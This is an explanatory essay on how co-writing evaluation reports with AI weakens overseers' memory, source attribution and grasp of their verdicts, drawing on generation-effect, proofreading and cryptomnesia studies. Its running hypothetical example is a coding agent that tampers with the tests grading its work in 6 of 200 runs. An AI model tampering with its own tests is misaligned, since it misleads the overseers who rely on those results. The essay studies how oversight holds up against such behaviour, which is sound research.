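# How drafting with AI affects a human overseer's grasp of their own judgments

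## What an overseer must retain, and how drafting with AI could weaken it

An overseer of AI is a person whose job is to check an AI system's work or behaviour and who is responsible for the verdict. Overseers test models, review code that AI systems have written, and report what they find. Many now write those reports and reviews with AI. Co-production means making a text or program partly alone and partly with an AI system that writes some of it. It saves time, but it may also leave overseers with a weaker grasp of what they signed, and so less able to find its mistakes later. Psychologists have studied how people remember their own work for decades, but most experiments on writing with AI date from 2025 and 2026, and their participants are mainly students, programmers and clinicians, very few of whom oversee AI for a living.

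Suppose an evaluator spends a week testing whether a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, will tamper with the tests that grade its work. The agent tampers in 6 of 200 runs. The evaluator gives the logs and some rough notes to an AI assistant, which drafts the findings. The evaluator reads the draft, moves a paragraph, softens a sentence and signs it. One conclusion is that the agent tampered only where its instructions were ambiguous. Three weeks later, a colleague who must decide whether to release the agent asks the evaluator whether that conclusion holds.

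### What the evaluator may have lost

The evaluator may have forgotten that the report contains such a conclusion, which is a failure of item memory, the memory of having encountered or worked on something. Or the evaluator may remember the sentence well but be unable to say whether it came from their own reading of the six logs or from the assistant, which is a failure of source memory. Source monitoring, the mental process of working out where a memory came from, can go wrong even when item memory is good. The source matters to the colleague because a pattern that only the assistant proposed needs more rechecking than one the evaluator saw in the logs.

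The evaluator may remember the sentence and who wrote it, but still be unable to explain what "ambiguous" meant or what result would have counted against the claim. Software researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between a person's understanding of their work and the understanding a later task needs. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) ties the definition to a specific task. This fits the evaluator, who may have understood the draft well enough to tidy it but not well enough to defend it.

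Psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, is a separate matter. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reviews earlier research indicating that people may see AI-assisted text as less theirs even when they asked for it and made the final decisions. A weak feeling of ownership doesn't make a correct report worse, and people can feel strongly attached to work they misunderstand. But it would matter if evaluators put less effort into correcting reports that didn't feel like theirs.

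The evaluator could also lose the skill to redo the work unaided, from sorting the runs to drawing the conclusion. Skills decay over months without practice, so drafting one report with AI would hardly weaken this one, but drafting that way for a year might.

### How much of this an overseer needs

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) offers a standard for scholars who use AI, though not for overseers. This standard, "authorial warrant", is a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims within their contribution. It applies to each claim separately, so nobody has to answer for the whole of a joint paper. The practical test is whether the person can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating the AI's output as sufficient justification, and final approval of a text does not meet that test.

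How much checking a person should do depends on what they delegated. Correcting the evaluator's grammar is routine work that does not ordinarily affect the substance of a judgment. But if the assistant suggests that the six runs share ambiguous instructions, and the evaluator adopts the idea, that is what Mirończuk calls cognitive delegation. Mirończuk allows this if the person evaluates the result appropriately. Here, that would mean rereading the six logs and looking for ambiguous instructions in the 194 runs where the agent behaved.

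The standard does not require the ability to produce the delegated result from scratch. That seems reasonable, since researchers rely on statistical software they could not write. But someone who can no longer do a task may also be worse at judging whether others have done it well, so losing the skill could indirectly weaken their warrant. Whether this happens is an empirical question. Mirończuk's proposals for cultivating and assessing warrant are conceptual, and nobody has tested them yet.

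Grasp of a judgment is a slightly wider notion, suited to people who face questions long after they sign. It means being able to recall a judgment, say where it came from, explain it, and defend or correct it. Good records can make up for part of this, since an evaluator who has forgotten the conclusion can reopen the logs and rebuild the argument in an afternoon. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which staff at AI laboratories explain their work aloud without AI analysis. Auditors weigh what the staff understood when they approved the work, because understanding acquired afterwards could not have informed the approval. An evaluator who rebuilt the argument later would therefore not get full credit.

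*Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight, points out that moral responsibility also typically depends on understanding: the person's actions must have caused the outcome, and the person must have understood the decision well enough. An evaluator who signs a verdict without a good grasp of it meets the first condition but may not meet the second, and so risks becoming a scapegoat for a verdict that nobody really reached.

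Staff at AI developers already delegate a good deal. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of leading does not require understanding. The AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects course and approves. The share had been under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but the index relies partly on ratings that Claude itself generated. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four human hours without help, up from 23% in March, though the increase may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. These figures describe the building of AI, and evaluation reports may differ. But OpenAI's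 *Research acceleration* (2026), an account from September, lists analysing experiments and communicating findings among the research activities in which agent use had grown since January, and these are close to what the evaluator's assistant did.

### The suspected chain

The suspicion is that an evaluator who drafts with an assistant writes less, so remembers and understands less, and so catches fewer errors when the colleague comes back. Each link needs its own evidence, because a study that supports one may not support the next.

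An evaluator who writes less could stay just as engaged by spending the saved hours on the logs. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants took about 14 and a half minutes on average to write a short program with an AI chat and almost 25 minutes without it. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they checked the two programs, so they apparently did not use the saved time for extra checking. However, no release decision depended on their work, and an overseer might behave differently.

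The claim that writing helps memory is based on the generation effect, in which people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read. Editing a draft falls between producing and reading, and how much it helps an evaluator remember probably depends on how substantial the edits are.

The last step, from a weaker grasp of the work to missed errors, is the least secure. A person can forget a sentence and still see that it is false when they reread it. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software developers, who reported that they more often lost track of what their code should do when they worked with AI. Yet their answers about finding and fixing bugs were practically the same with and without AI. These are self-reports, not counts of missed bugs, so they cannot rule out the last step. They do show that, in people's experience, a weaker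 grasp of the work need not come with more trouble handling errors.

If a study finds that people catch fewer errors after drafting with AI, that does not show that memory was the reason, because the AI may also write in a style unfamiliar to them. Eight of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they understood generated code less well because it differed from what they had expected, for instance by using functions they did not know.

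### Compared with what

Whether drafting with AI weakens an overseer's grasp depends on what the overseer would otherwise have done. The usual comparison is with a report the evaluator writes unaided. But in some teams a junior colleague would have drafted the findings, so the relevant comparison is with another person's text. When time is short, the alternative may be no report at all, only a line in a spreadsheet and whatever the evaluator remembers. An AI draft could be worse than the evaluator's own prose and still be much better than the spreadsheet.

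In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, each of 35 participants wrote one program alone, wrote another with AI, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had made with AI and 66.9% in the code they had never seen. Using AI did some harm compared with working alone, but participants still learned a good deal from prompting and checking, since they found more errors than in unfamiliar code. The unseen code is only a loose stand-in for a colleague's work, because an AI had generated two of the three ready-made solutions and each solution contained five errors, while the other programs had four. The experiment also had no condition to represent a report that never gets written, which would be hard to include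 because participants would have nothing to search for errors.

### Inserted errors and original errors

An inserted error is a mistake that experimenters add to a finished text or program to see whether its author notices. An original error was in the draft from the start, whether the person or the AI made it.

An evaluator who remembers signing a report that said "6 of 200 runs" will notice, without any reasoning, if someone later changes it to "16 of 200 runs". But memory does not help if the assistant misread one of the logs and the claim about ambiguous instructions was already false when the evaluator signed, because the version they remember contains the mistake. A good memory might even make the false claim feel familiar and therefore safe. To catch it, the evaluator has to go back to the evidence or see that the conclusion does not follow.

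Oertel and colleagues inserted errors into programs that had already passed a set of tests. Participants found 124 of 140 errors in their own code and 112 of 140 in code made with AI. They said they spotted 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. On those averages, they found about 74 errors from memory and 50 in other ways in their own code, compared with about 38 and 74 in the AI-assisted code. The whole advantage of self-written code therefore came from errors that participants said they spotted from memory. The lower number found in other ways doesn't show that they reasoned worse about their own programs, since someone who remembers a line doesn't need to reason about it. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have measured recall more than comprehension, although participants who rated their own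 understanding higher also found errors faster.

Errors like the inserted ones also occur at work, such as when a coworker later makes a careless edit or an AI agent changes a file without saying so. But the colleague in the example is asking about an original error, which is the more usual question for an overseer. An experiment with inserted errors answers that question only to the extent that participants found the errors through understanding rather than memory of the earlier wording.

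### Reading the numbers

The gap between 88.5% and 80% is 8.5 percentage points. Oertel and colleagues also describe it as 11% more errors found. Both figures are correct, since 88.5 is about 11% larger than 80, but the relative one nearly always sounds bigger.

An odds ratio can make a difference sound bigger than the percentages do. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students programmed without AI and 29 with it, and immediately afterwards each tried to recall a line of their own code. Of the students without AI, 22 (84.6%) recalled a line accurately, compared with 14 (48.3%) of those with AI, a gap of about 36 percentage points. The odds are the number who succeeded divided by the number who failed. Counting partial recall as failure, the odds were 22/4 = 5.5 without AI and 14/15 ≈ 0.93 with it. Dividing 5.5 by 0.93 gives an odds ratio of about 5.9, where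 1 would mean no difference. But the students without AI were 1.75 times as likely to recall a line accurately, not six times as likely.

Some experiments measure a score, such as marks on a quiz, and different quizzes have different scales. A standardised effect size puts them on a common one by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

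d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. Hedges' g, which many papers report, is the same quantity with a correction for small samples.

The two programming experiments also differ in whom they compare. The student experiment compares between participants, with different people working with and without AI. The stronger programmers may have ended up in one group by chance, and only a larger sample guards against that. Oertel and colleagues compare within participants, so each person works under both conditions and a smaller sample can reveal a real difference. The risk is that practice in one condition affects performance in the next, or that people guess the purpose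 and change their behaviour. Oertel and colleagues therefore kept the error-finding task secret until everyone had finished programming, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. An overseer, by contrast, knows from the start that someone may ask questions later. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence from 1996 that people who see themselves as accountable for a decision do more to verify it, so surprise tests may overstate what a conscientious evaluator would lose.

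## Writing something yourself: what it does for memory and for finding mistakes

The suspicion about drafting with AI starts from the idea that writing something helps a person remember it. The evidence for this is strong for single words but much weaker for longer texts. Writing a text may even make people worse at finding its mistakes, because they sometimes overlook errors in text they know too well. Most participants in these experiments were university students, and none was checking the work of an AI system.

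### The original experiments

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, asked whether people remember a word better when they produce it than when they read it. Some earlier researchers had let people make up their own words, and those people might have picked words that were easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf therefore set up the task so that everyone ended up with the same words.

In the first experiment, 24 psychology students at the University of Toronto each went through 100 cards. Some students, the readers, saw complete pairs, such as "rapid – fast". The others, the generators, saw "rapid – f", knew that the missing word was a synonym, and came up with "fast". Other cards used opposites (long – short), rhymes (save – cave), members of a category (ruby – diamond) and loose associations (lamp – light). Everyone said both words aloud once, so the generators got no extra practice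 saying them.

Straight afterwards, the students circled the one word they had met before in each of 100 sets of three. Generators recognised more words than readers and felt more confident about their correct answers. The advantage did not differ reliably between the rules, and it made no difference whether students had four seconds per card or set their own pace.

Four more experiments tested how far the finding extended. In one, 12 students each generated some words and read others, and the advantage of generating words was just as clear. Half of them did not know that a test was coming. They recognised 77% of the words, compared with 72% for those who knew, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 12 students studied a list five times and wrote down what they remembered after each round, without cues. They also did better on the words they had generated, though the gap narrowed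 in the last two rounds. In the final experiment, students who saw the first word of each rhyming pair recalled 68% of the second words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

Slamecka and Graf also tested memory for the words nobody had to produce, such as "save" in "save – c". Generators had to use these words to find the answer, yet they recognised them no better than readers did. The recall results were less clear. Participants recalled 53% of these words after generating and 51% after reading, and Slamecka and Graf wanted a larger sample before drawing a conclusion. If the pattern holds for reports, evaluators would remember the sentences they wrote, but not necessarily the rest of the material they worked with. Writing a careful prompt might help them remember the prompt more than the assistant's reply.

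### How large the advantage is

Many psychologists have repeated the experiment since. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, covered 310 experiments from 126 articles. Bertsch and colleagues had published an earlier meta-analysis in 2007. Both dealt mainly with simple material such as word pairs. Schindler and Richter (2025), in *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, give these effect sizes from the two, as values of d:

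| Condition | Bertsch and colleagues | McCurdy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same people generate and read | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Different people generate and read | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Participants do not expect a test | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Participants expect a test | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Test comes more than a day later | 0.64 | 1.34 |

The newer estimates are 1.6 to 2.8 times as large as the older ones, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. With a d of 0.28, the average person who generates the material outscores about 61% of those who read it, and with a d of 0.79, about 79%. But in both meta-analyses the advantage was bigger when the same people both generated and read, when they weren't warned of a test, and when the test came after a longer delay.

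The advantage of writing something yourself is smaller in comparisons between participants, such as one between an evaluator who hands whole reports to an assistant and a colleague who writes whole reports alone. The advantage is larger in comparisons within participants, which resemble the case of an evaluator who writes the conclusions and leaves the methods section to the assistant.

An evaluator also usually expects questions, which again suggests that the smaller figures apply. Schindler and Richter suggest that people who expect a test already do some of the thinking that generating would have prompted. But expecting an occasional question from a colleague is a weaker incentive than expecting an exam, and an evaluator who has signed 40 reports without a query may hardly expect one. The delay suggests a larger advantage, because questions often come weeks after signing and the advantage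 was largest at the longest delays. Each figure in the table describes one condition at a time, so the table doesn't show the effect for someone who writes everything the same way, half expects questions and gets them three weeks later.

### Why producing a word helps

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The answer matters for an evaluator because the explanations differ on whether careful reading could make up for not writing.

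The oldest explanation is that producing a word takes more mental effort than reading it, and this effort leaves a stronger memory. If effort is the whole explanation, an evaluator who works hard at checking an AI draft might remember it about as well as one who wrote it.

Another explanation is that people who generate some words and read others in the same session may shift their attention to the generated ones, rehearsing them more and neglecting the rest. Generating would then redistribute memory without adding to it. An evaluator who wrote only the conclusions would remember them better, but would remember the AI's paragraphs worse than if the AI had written everything. This fits the smaller advantage found when each participant only generates or only reads. But both meta-analyses still found an advantage in those comparisons, which McCurdy and colleagues argue counts against this account.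 Shifting attention can therefore explain only part of the advantage.

The most prominent explanation is that generating a word makes people think about what distinguishes it from other words and how it relates to the cue and the rest of the list. Thinking about what distinguishes a word mainly helps people recognise it later, while thinking about its relations mainly helps them recall it. This predicts an advantage on both recognition and recall tests, which the meta-analyses found. However, an explanation based on effort could predict the same result.

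Slamecka and Graf doubted that people remember words they generate better simply because they think more deeply about meaning, since rhymes, which depend on sound, produced about as large an advantage as synonyms. They also considered the possibility that generating a word is a form of recall, in which the person retrieves "fast" from what they already know, and that this practice makes the word easier to remember later.

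Researchers testing the effort explanation previously inferred effort from task difficulty or reaction times. Grudzien and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, measured pupil size instead, because pupils widen during mental work. Students at the University of Oregon studied word pairs for five seconds each. Some pairs were complete, while others lacked the vowels in the second word ("r _ _ m" for "room"). The students then saw the first word of each pair and typed the second.

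In the first experiment, 41 students recalled 54% of the words they had completed and 49% of those they had read. Their pupils widened more for the incomplete words. In a later experiment, 46 students said the words aloud, which confirmed that they usually generated the intended word. They recalled 59% of the words they had completed and 51% of those they had read.

The advantage disappeared when different people did the two tasks. A group of 41 students completed every word, another 41 read every word, and both groups recalled 56%. The first group's pupils still dilated more, so these students apparently worked harder without remembering more. This result is consistent with the contrast between the tasks mattering more than effort. But the groups were too small for the result to be conclusive. If the true advantage were a d of 0.28, as in the older meta-analysis, an experiment of this size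 would fail to detect it about three times in four.

Harder tasks did not lead to better memory either. Fifty students recalled 58% of words that were easy to complete ("accept – r _ j _ ct"), 50% of harder ones ("cabin – c _ v _ rn") and 43% of those they had only read. Grudzien and Unsworth had expected the harder words to be recalled best. They suggest that students may have guessed some of the easy ones on the test.

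Finally, Grudzien and Unsworth combined the three experiments in which each student both generated and read words, and adjusted for how much more each student's pupils had widened for generated words than for read ones. The effect shrank from 0.19 to 0.07 on a scale of explained variation, but did not disappear. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it only tentatively suggests that effort accounts for much, but not all, of the advantage.

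### From words to texts

Remembering an argument in a report is different from remembering a list of words. Researchers have studied "text generation", in which people must produce part of a text before they can read it properly, for example by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 20 such studies, Schindler and Richter found an average advantage over reading of g = 0.41. Putting scrambled sentences in order worked particularly well for explanatory texts (g = 0.77).

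The usual theory is that a generation task helps only if it prompts thinking that the text or the reader's own habits would not have prompted anyway. Explanatory texts already draw attention to individual facts and concepts, so readers benefit from working out how the sentences connect. Stories already have a familiar structure, so readers benefit more from a task that makes them look at single words. If this is right, an evaluator who has spent a week working out how six runs relate may gain little from writing the connections down, because they have already done that thinking.

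Some details of the 2023 meta-analysis are discouraging for people who write long reports and answer questions about them weeks later. The advantage was smallest, at g = 0.33, when the test came one to 14 days after learning, although the differences between delays were not statistically significant. For texts longer than 900 words, the advantage was not significant.

Schindler and Richter's 2025 paper reports seven experiments using real textbook material, with 631 participants in the final samples. Participants studied 12 six-sentence passages from a chapter on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning. They either read a passage as printed or got its sentences in scrambled order and had to rearrange them. They then wrote down all they could remember about each topic, and in six of the experiments they also answered multiple-choice questions. The experiments varied whether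 people expected a test, how long they could study, when the test took place and whether the same people did both tasks. In four experiments, the samples included trainee teachers who needed the material for an exam.

Rearranging the sentences did not improve written recall in any of the seven experiments, and in four of them it made recall worse. When the test came a week later, readers recalled 34% of the ideas and people who had rearranged the sentences recalled 25%.

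On the multiple-choice questions, rearranging the sentences had a benefit over reading in one of six experiments. Its 152 participants had no time limit and weren't warned about a test. Both groups averaged 78% correct, and the benefit appeared only in a statistical model that adjusted for study time and other differences between the groups. The benefit was small for the time it took, since people who rearranged the sentences spent about 24 minutes on the passages, while readers spent less than ten.

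One reason may be time pressure. In five of the experiments, participants had only two or three minutes per passage, and some said they took shortcuts, such as putting sentences with examples at the end. They also made many mistakes, on average putting 57% to 68% of neighbouring sentences together correctly, so they were partly studying jumbled text. The passages were short and came from a single book, and Schindler and Richter had not registered their plans in advance. But most of the earlier studies that found a benefit also shared the same learning material, so the benefit may have been specific to it.

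The advantage of generating therefore mostly disappeared with real textbook material. Writing a report may still leave a better memory of it than reading one, because the participants worked with someone else's sentences and never decided what to claim or how to put it. Their task was closer to what the evaluator does when moving a paragraph in an AI draft, and there is little reason to think that moving a paragraph helps the evaluator remember it.

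Composing a report also differs from the word experiments in that evaluators choose their own words, which favours writing. Slamecka and Graf didn't let people choose their own words because that would have distorted the comparison. If people choose words that come easily to them, and such words are easier to remember, then evaluators will remember a report in their own words more easily, whatever the act of writing adds.

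### Finding mistakes in familiar text

Knowing a text well could make it harder to check. Someone who remembers what a sentence should say may read the intended word instead of the printed one. In the early 1990s, psychologists tested this by having people spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. The experimenters then inserted errors, such as changing "student life" to "student like". Twenty minutes after writing, participants proofread either their own essay, another person's essay that they had already read in a correct version, or another person's essay that was new to them.

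Participants found more errors in another person's essay when they had read it before than when it was new, but they did worst on their own essays. In a second experiment, participants proofread two weeks after writing, and the disadvantage disappeared. The psychologists concluded that it came from extreme familiarity with the text rather than from having written it.

Moderate familiarity, though, tends to help. *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy and Begin, 1984) reports experiments in which people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. The results suggested that people still analysed both the appearance and the meaning of the words in these passages, but more efficiently, rather than skimming and happening to notice the errors.

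Later experiments have not settled whether people's own writing is harder for them to check. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people wrote an essay, then searched for a particular letter in it and in an essay by someone else. They missed the letter less often in their own essays. They were looking for correct letters rather than mistakes, but the result shows that people can look closely at the letters in a text they have just written.

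An experiment on collaborative writing, published in 2009, came closer to an evaluator's situation. A computer program inserted errors into a passage the participant had written and a passage by someone else. It changed short grammatical words into other real words, which an ordinary spelling checker would have had trouble catching. The results favoured the idea that these errors stand out in people's own text because the writer did not make them, over the idea that people skip the errors because they can predict each word. The results also suggested that such errors stand out less once someone has substantially changed the look of the text, as can happen when colleagues paste a report into a new template.

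Writing from a source may make people feel more familiar with it without making them better at checking it. In experiments from 2005, some participants read a correct passage and retyped it, while others wrote an essay based on it. Both activities made later proofreading faster, but only retyping made it more accurate. The researchers suggested that generating text makes it feel so familiar that people see what they expect to see.

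The most recent attempt to measure the disadvantage, in 2022, used two eye-tracking experiments. The first found no difference between proofreading one's own writing and someone else's. In the second, participants studied their own text until they knew it extremely well, and then found slightly fewer errors in it, but the difference was not statistically significant. How people read mattered more. Those who looked at more places in the text and spent longer on it found more errors.

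The evidence that people are blind to errors in their own writing is weak. The clearest support comes from an experiment in which people checked their text only 20 minutes after finishing it. Later studies found either no reliable difference or that people did better on their own text. Differences in method may matter, since a misspelt word, a wrong but real word and a missed letter need different kinds of attention. People probably check their own writing about as well as other people's, except perhaps right after finishing it or when they know it almost by heart.

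### What this predicts for AI drafts

An evaluator who lets an assistant draft a report will probably remember its wording less well, but may notice its mistakes more easily. The prediction about memory is more likely to be right, although the experiments with texts suggest that the evaluator could remember the overall argument almost as well.

If evaluators find mistakes more easily in a draft they didn't write, that advantage should be largest on the day they sign the report. A report they wrote themselves is then extremely familiar, while an AI draft resembles an essay by someone else that they have read once or twice. People found the most errors in that kind of text in research from the early 1990s. By the time the colleague asks questions three weeks later, evaluators can read their own prose almost as if someone else had written it. The AI draft's advantage has probably gone by then,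 but they would still remember less of it than of a report they had written themselves.

These experiments also used only inserted errors, most of which participants could see without knowing the subject. A reader who didn't write the draft may catch "ambitious instructions" where it should say "ambiguous instructions", but not an error that came from misreading a log. Being less familiar with the work doesn't always help people find inserted errors, either. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, programmers found more of them in code they had written alone than in code they had made with AI.

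Few evaluators accept an AI draft as it is or write everything themselves. They ask for three versions of a sentence, choose one and change a few words. Choosing and editing fall somewhere between generating and reading, and older experiments described by Grudzien and Unsworth suggest where. In 1980, McFarland and colleagues had some participants produce a word that fitted a sentence, while others judged whether a given word fitted. Both tasks required thinking about meaning, but the participants who produced words remembered them better. In a 1989 experiment by Hertel, people either solved word puzzles, checked a given solution or worked out which rule had led to it. Working out the rule took the most attention, judging by how slowly people reacted to a tone, but they remembered those solutions no better than the ones they had only checked. Their memory was best for the solutions they had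 generated.

This result suggests that an overseer who carefully judges the AI's sentences, as a responsible evaluator does, may not remember them as well as if they had written them, even when the judging is harder work. However, the puzzles were much simpler than an evaluation report, and people who are accountable for their verdicts may think about a sentence in ways that Hertel's participants had no reason to.

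How much an edit helps probably depends on how much the draft leaves the editor to decide. McCurdy and colleagues call the information that limits what a person can produce "generation constraint". The cue "reply – an____" leaves almost no choice, while a request for any related word leaves a lot. McCurdy, Leach and Leshikar (2017), in *The generation effect revisited*, found that people remembered more when they had fewer constraints, and the larger meta-analysis confirmed that constraint affects the size of the advantage. An evaluator who changes "only" to "mainly" in an AI sentence is tightly constrained, and may later remember the change but not the sentence around it. An evaluator who deletes the sentence, rereads the six logs and writes down what they have in common has far more freedom, and is in effect writing that part of the report alone.

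## Remembering which ideas and sentences were one's own

An evaluator who edits an AI draft can easily misremember where a conclusion came from, because their thinking and the assistant's end up in the same sentences. In an experiment published in 2026, people who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually remembered it about a week later as their own. The participants were members of the public working on everyday problems, and nothing important depended on their answers.

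### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists usually explain such mistakes with the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). It holds that people infer a memory's origin from what the memory contains, such as how something looked, where and when it happened, and whether they had to think hard about it. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of imagined events usually have less sensory detail than memories of real ones, and more traces of deliberate thinking.

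An evaluator who can picture a particular log on the screen will conclude that they read it. If they remember struggling to see what the six runs had in common, they will conclude that they found the pattern themselves. These conclusions are usually right, but memories from different sources can be alike. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, and an evaluator can struggle just as hard over a sentence that the assistant proposed.

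People make most of these judgments quickly, and when a memory has little detail they rely on how familiar it feels. They can also reason more carefully. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day. Johnson and Mitchell say people usually take this care when a mistake would be serious, which should help overseers. But care cannot bring back details a person never took in, for instance because they were distracted while reading the draft. Errors are also more common when the possible sources are similar or when people have little time to decide.

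People confuse what they read with what they concluded from it. In an experiment from the 1970s, participants heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and often remembered hearing that he broke it. Even without an AI assistant, an evaluator who read a loosely worded instruction and guessed that the agent had misunderstood it might later remember the log as showing a misunderstanding.

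### Claiming a partner's ideas

Mistaking someone else's idea for one's own is called unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. Brown and Murphy began experimental research on it in 1989. In their study, groups of people took turns suggesting answers to a problem. Later, each person tried to recall only their own answers and then to think of new ones. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas in 3% to 9% of cases. Participants in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

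The source monitoring framework predicts that people will more often misremember whose idea something was when two sources are hard to tell apart. Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, tested this with people who solved puzzles with a partner. Participants claimed more of their partner's solutions as their own when the two partners' solutions were harder to distinguish. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports that similarity and distraction both affect how often people make this mistake. If an AI assistant imitates an evaluator's style, the evaluator will therefore probably find it harder to remember which contributions were the assistant's.

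Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, found that people who improve someone else's idea are more likely to recall it as their own a week later. Students in groups of four took turns thinking of new uses for objects such as a brick. Straight afterwards, they wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others and did nothing with the rest. When they tried to list their own ideas a week later, they wrongly included an average of about 1.4 of every 12 of other people's ideas that they had improved, compared with 0.3 of every 12 they had left alone. In a second experiment, with suggestions for improving university and city life, the averages were 1.6 and 0.6. Picturing an idea made no reliable difference in either experiment.

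Perfect and Stark argue that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, so the two leave similar traces in memory. In their group's earlier experiments, participants' tendency to remember ideas they had improved as their own persisted when they had a financial incentive to avoid it, and it grew with the delay before the test. It depended on how many improvements they made, but not on whether they believed the idea was good. An evaluator who reworks the assistant's conclusion is therefore more likely to mistake it for their own than one who only reads it.

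People don't always err in their own favour, though. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked some participants to recall their own ideas and others to recall their partner's. Those recalling their partner's ideas wrongly included their own more often than those recalling their own wrongly included their partner's. In an older experiment described in the paper, people also credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed others' ideas, but the reverse was true of ideas they had improved.

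### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people make similar mistakes with a chatbot. The participants were adults in the United States and the United Kingdom, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or how a family doctor could help older patients remember their medicine. For each problem, they entered five ideas of one to three keywords each, working alone on half of the problems and with the chatbot on the rest. They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and with the chatbot.

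Some sentences were entirely a participant's own, and for others the AI supplied both the idea and the wording. In the mixed cases, either the participant wrote up an AI idea or the AI wrote up the participant's idea.

About six days later, 184 participants returned for a surprise memory test. They saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they remembered working on each. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then whether they had written the text alone or with AI support. They were not shown the original keywords again, so they had to think back to the idea behind the sentence.

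| Idea | Wording | Remembered working on it | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the wording's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model. The raw averages are lower. Participants recognised 86.9% of their sentences on average, probably because a few people recognised very little and lowered the average, whereas the model describes a typical participant. The 97.6% estimate may also be slightly too low, since the odds ratios that Zindulka and colleagues report imply about 98.3%.

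Item memory was good but clearly worse with AI. Participants failed to recognise about 2% of the sentences they had made alone and about 12% of those made with AI at both steps. The AI's wording impaired memory more than its ideas did, which fits the generation effect. However, participants also wrongly remembered working on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had worked on. One of these sentences proposed "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" for collecting microplastics, which ought to have been easy to reject. Some of their correct recognition may therefore have come from familiarity with the topic.

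Source memory suffered much more, especially for ideas. Participants correctly identified an idea's source 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves, but only 37.7% of the time when they had written up an AI idea in their own words.

### From odds to percentages

Zindulka and colleagues describe that drop as a 95% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, or an odds ratio of 0.05. To turn the ratio into a percentage, start with the odds for sentences that participants made alone, multiply by the odds ratio and convert back:

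odds without AI = 92.4 / 7.6 ≈ 12.2

odds with an AI idea and own wording = 12.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.61

probability = 0.61 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 0.38

This matches the 37.7% in the table, allowing for rounding. The share of correct answers fell by about 55 percentage points, or 59% of its starting value.

The odds ratio for the opposite mixture, a person's own idea in the AI's wording, was 0.14. If the two effects only multiplied together, the odds of a correct answer for sentences made entirely with AI would be 12.2 × 0.05 × 0.14 ≈ 0.085, or 8% correct. But the model also includes an interaction term that multiplies those odds by 45.3, which raises them to about 3.9, or 79% correct. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from mixing the two sources.

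### Why 37.7% is worse than guessing

Participants said they had come up with the AI's idea on their own in 62.3% of cases. The question had only two answers, so guessing would have produced errors about half the time. Forgetting alone cannot explain an error rate this far above chance, so something biased participants towards claiming the AI's ideas.

Participants had worked out how to express the idea, and they correctly remembered that the sentence was theirs. The source monitoring framework suggests that they also took their memory of this effort as evidence that the idea was theirs. Perfect and Stark's students made the same kind of mistake after improving other people's ideas.

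The participants still had some memory of where the ideas came from. In sentences they had worded themselves, they credited the AI with 37.7% of the AI's ideas and 7.6% of their own. In sentences the AI had worded, they credited it with 79.3% of its ideas and 36% of their own. Who wrote the sentence shifted their answers by 28 to 42 percentage points, about as much as who had the idea, which shifted them by 30 to 43.

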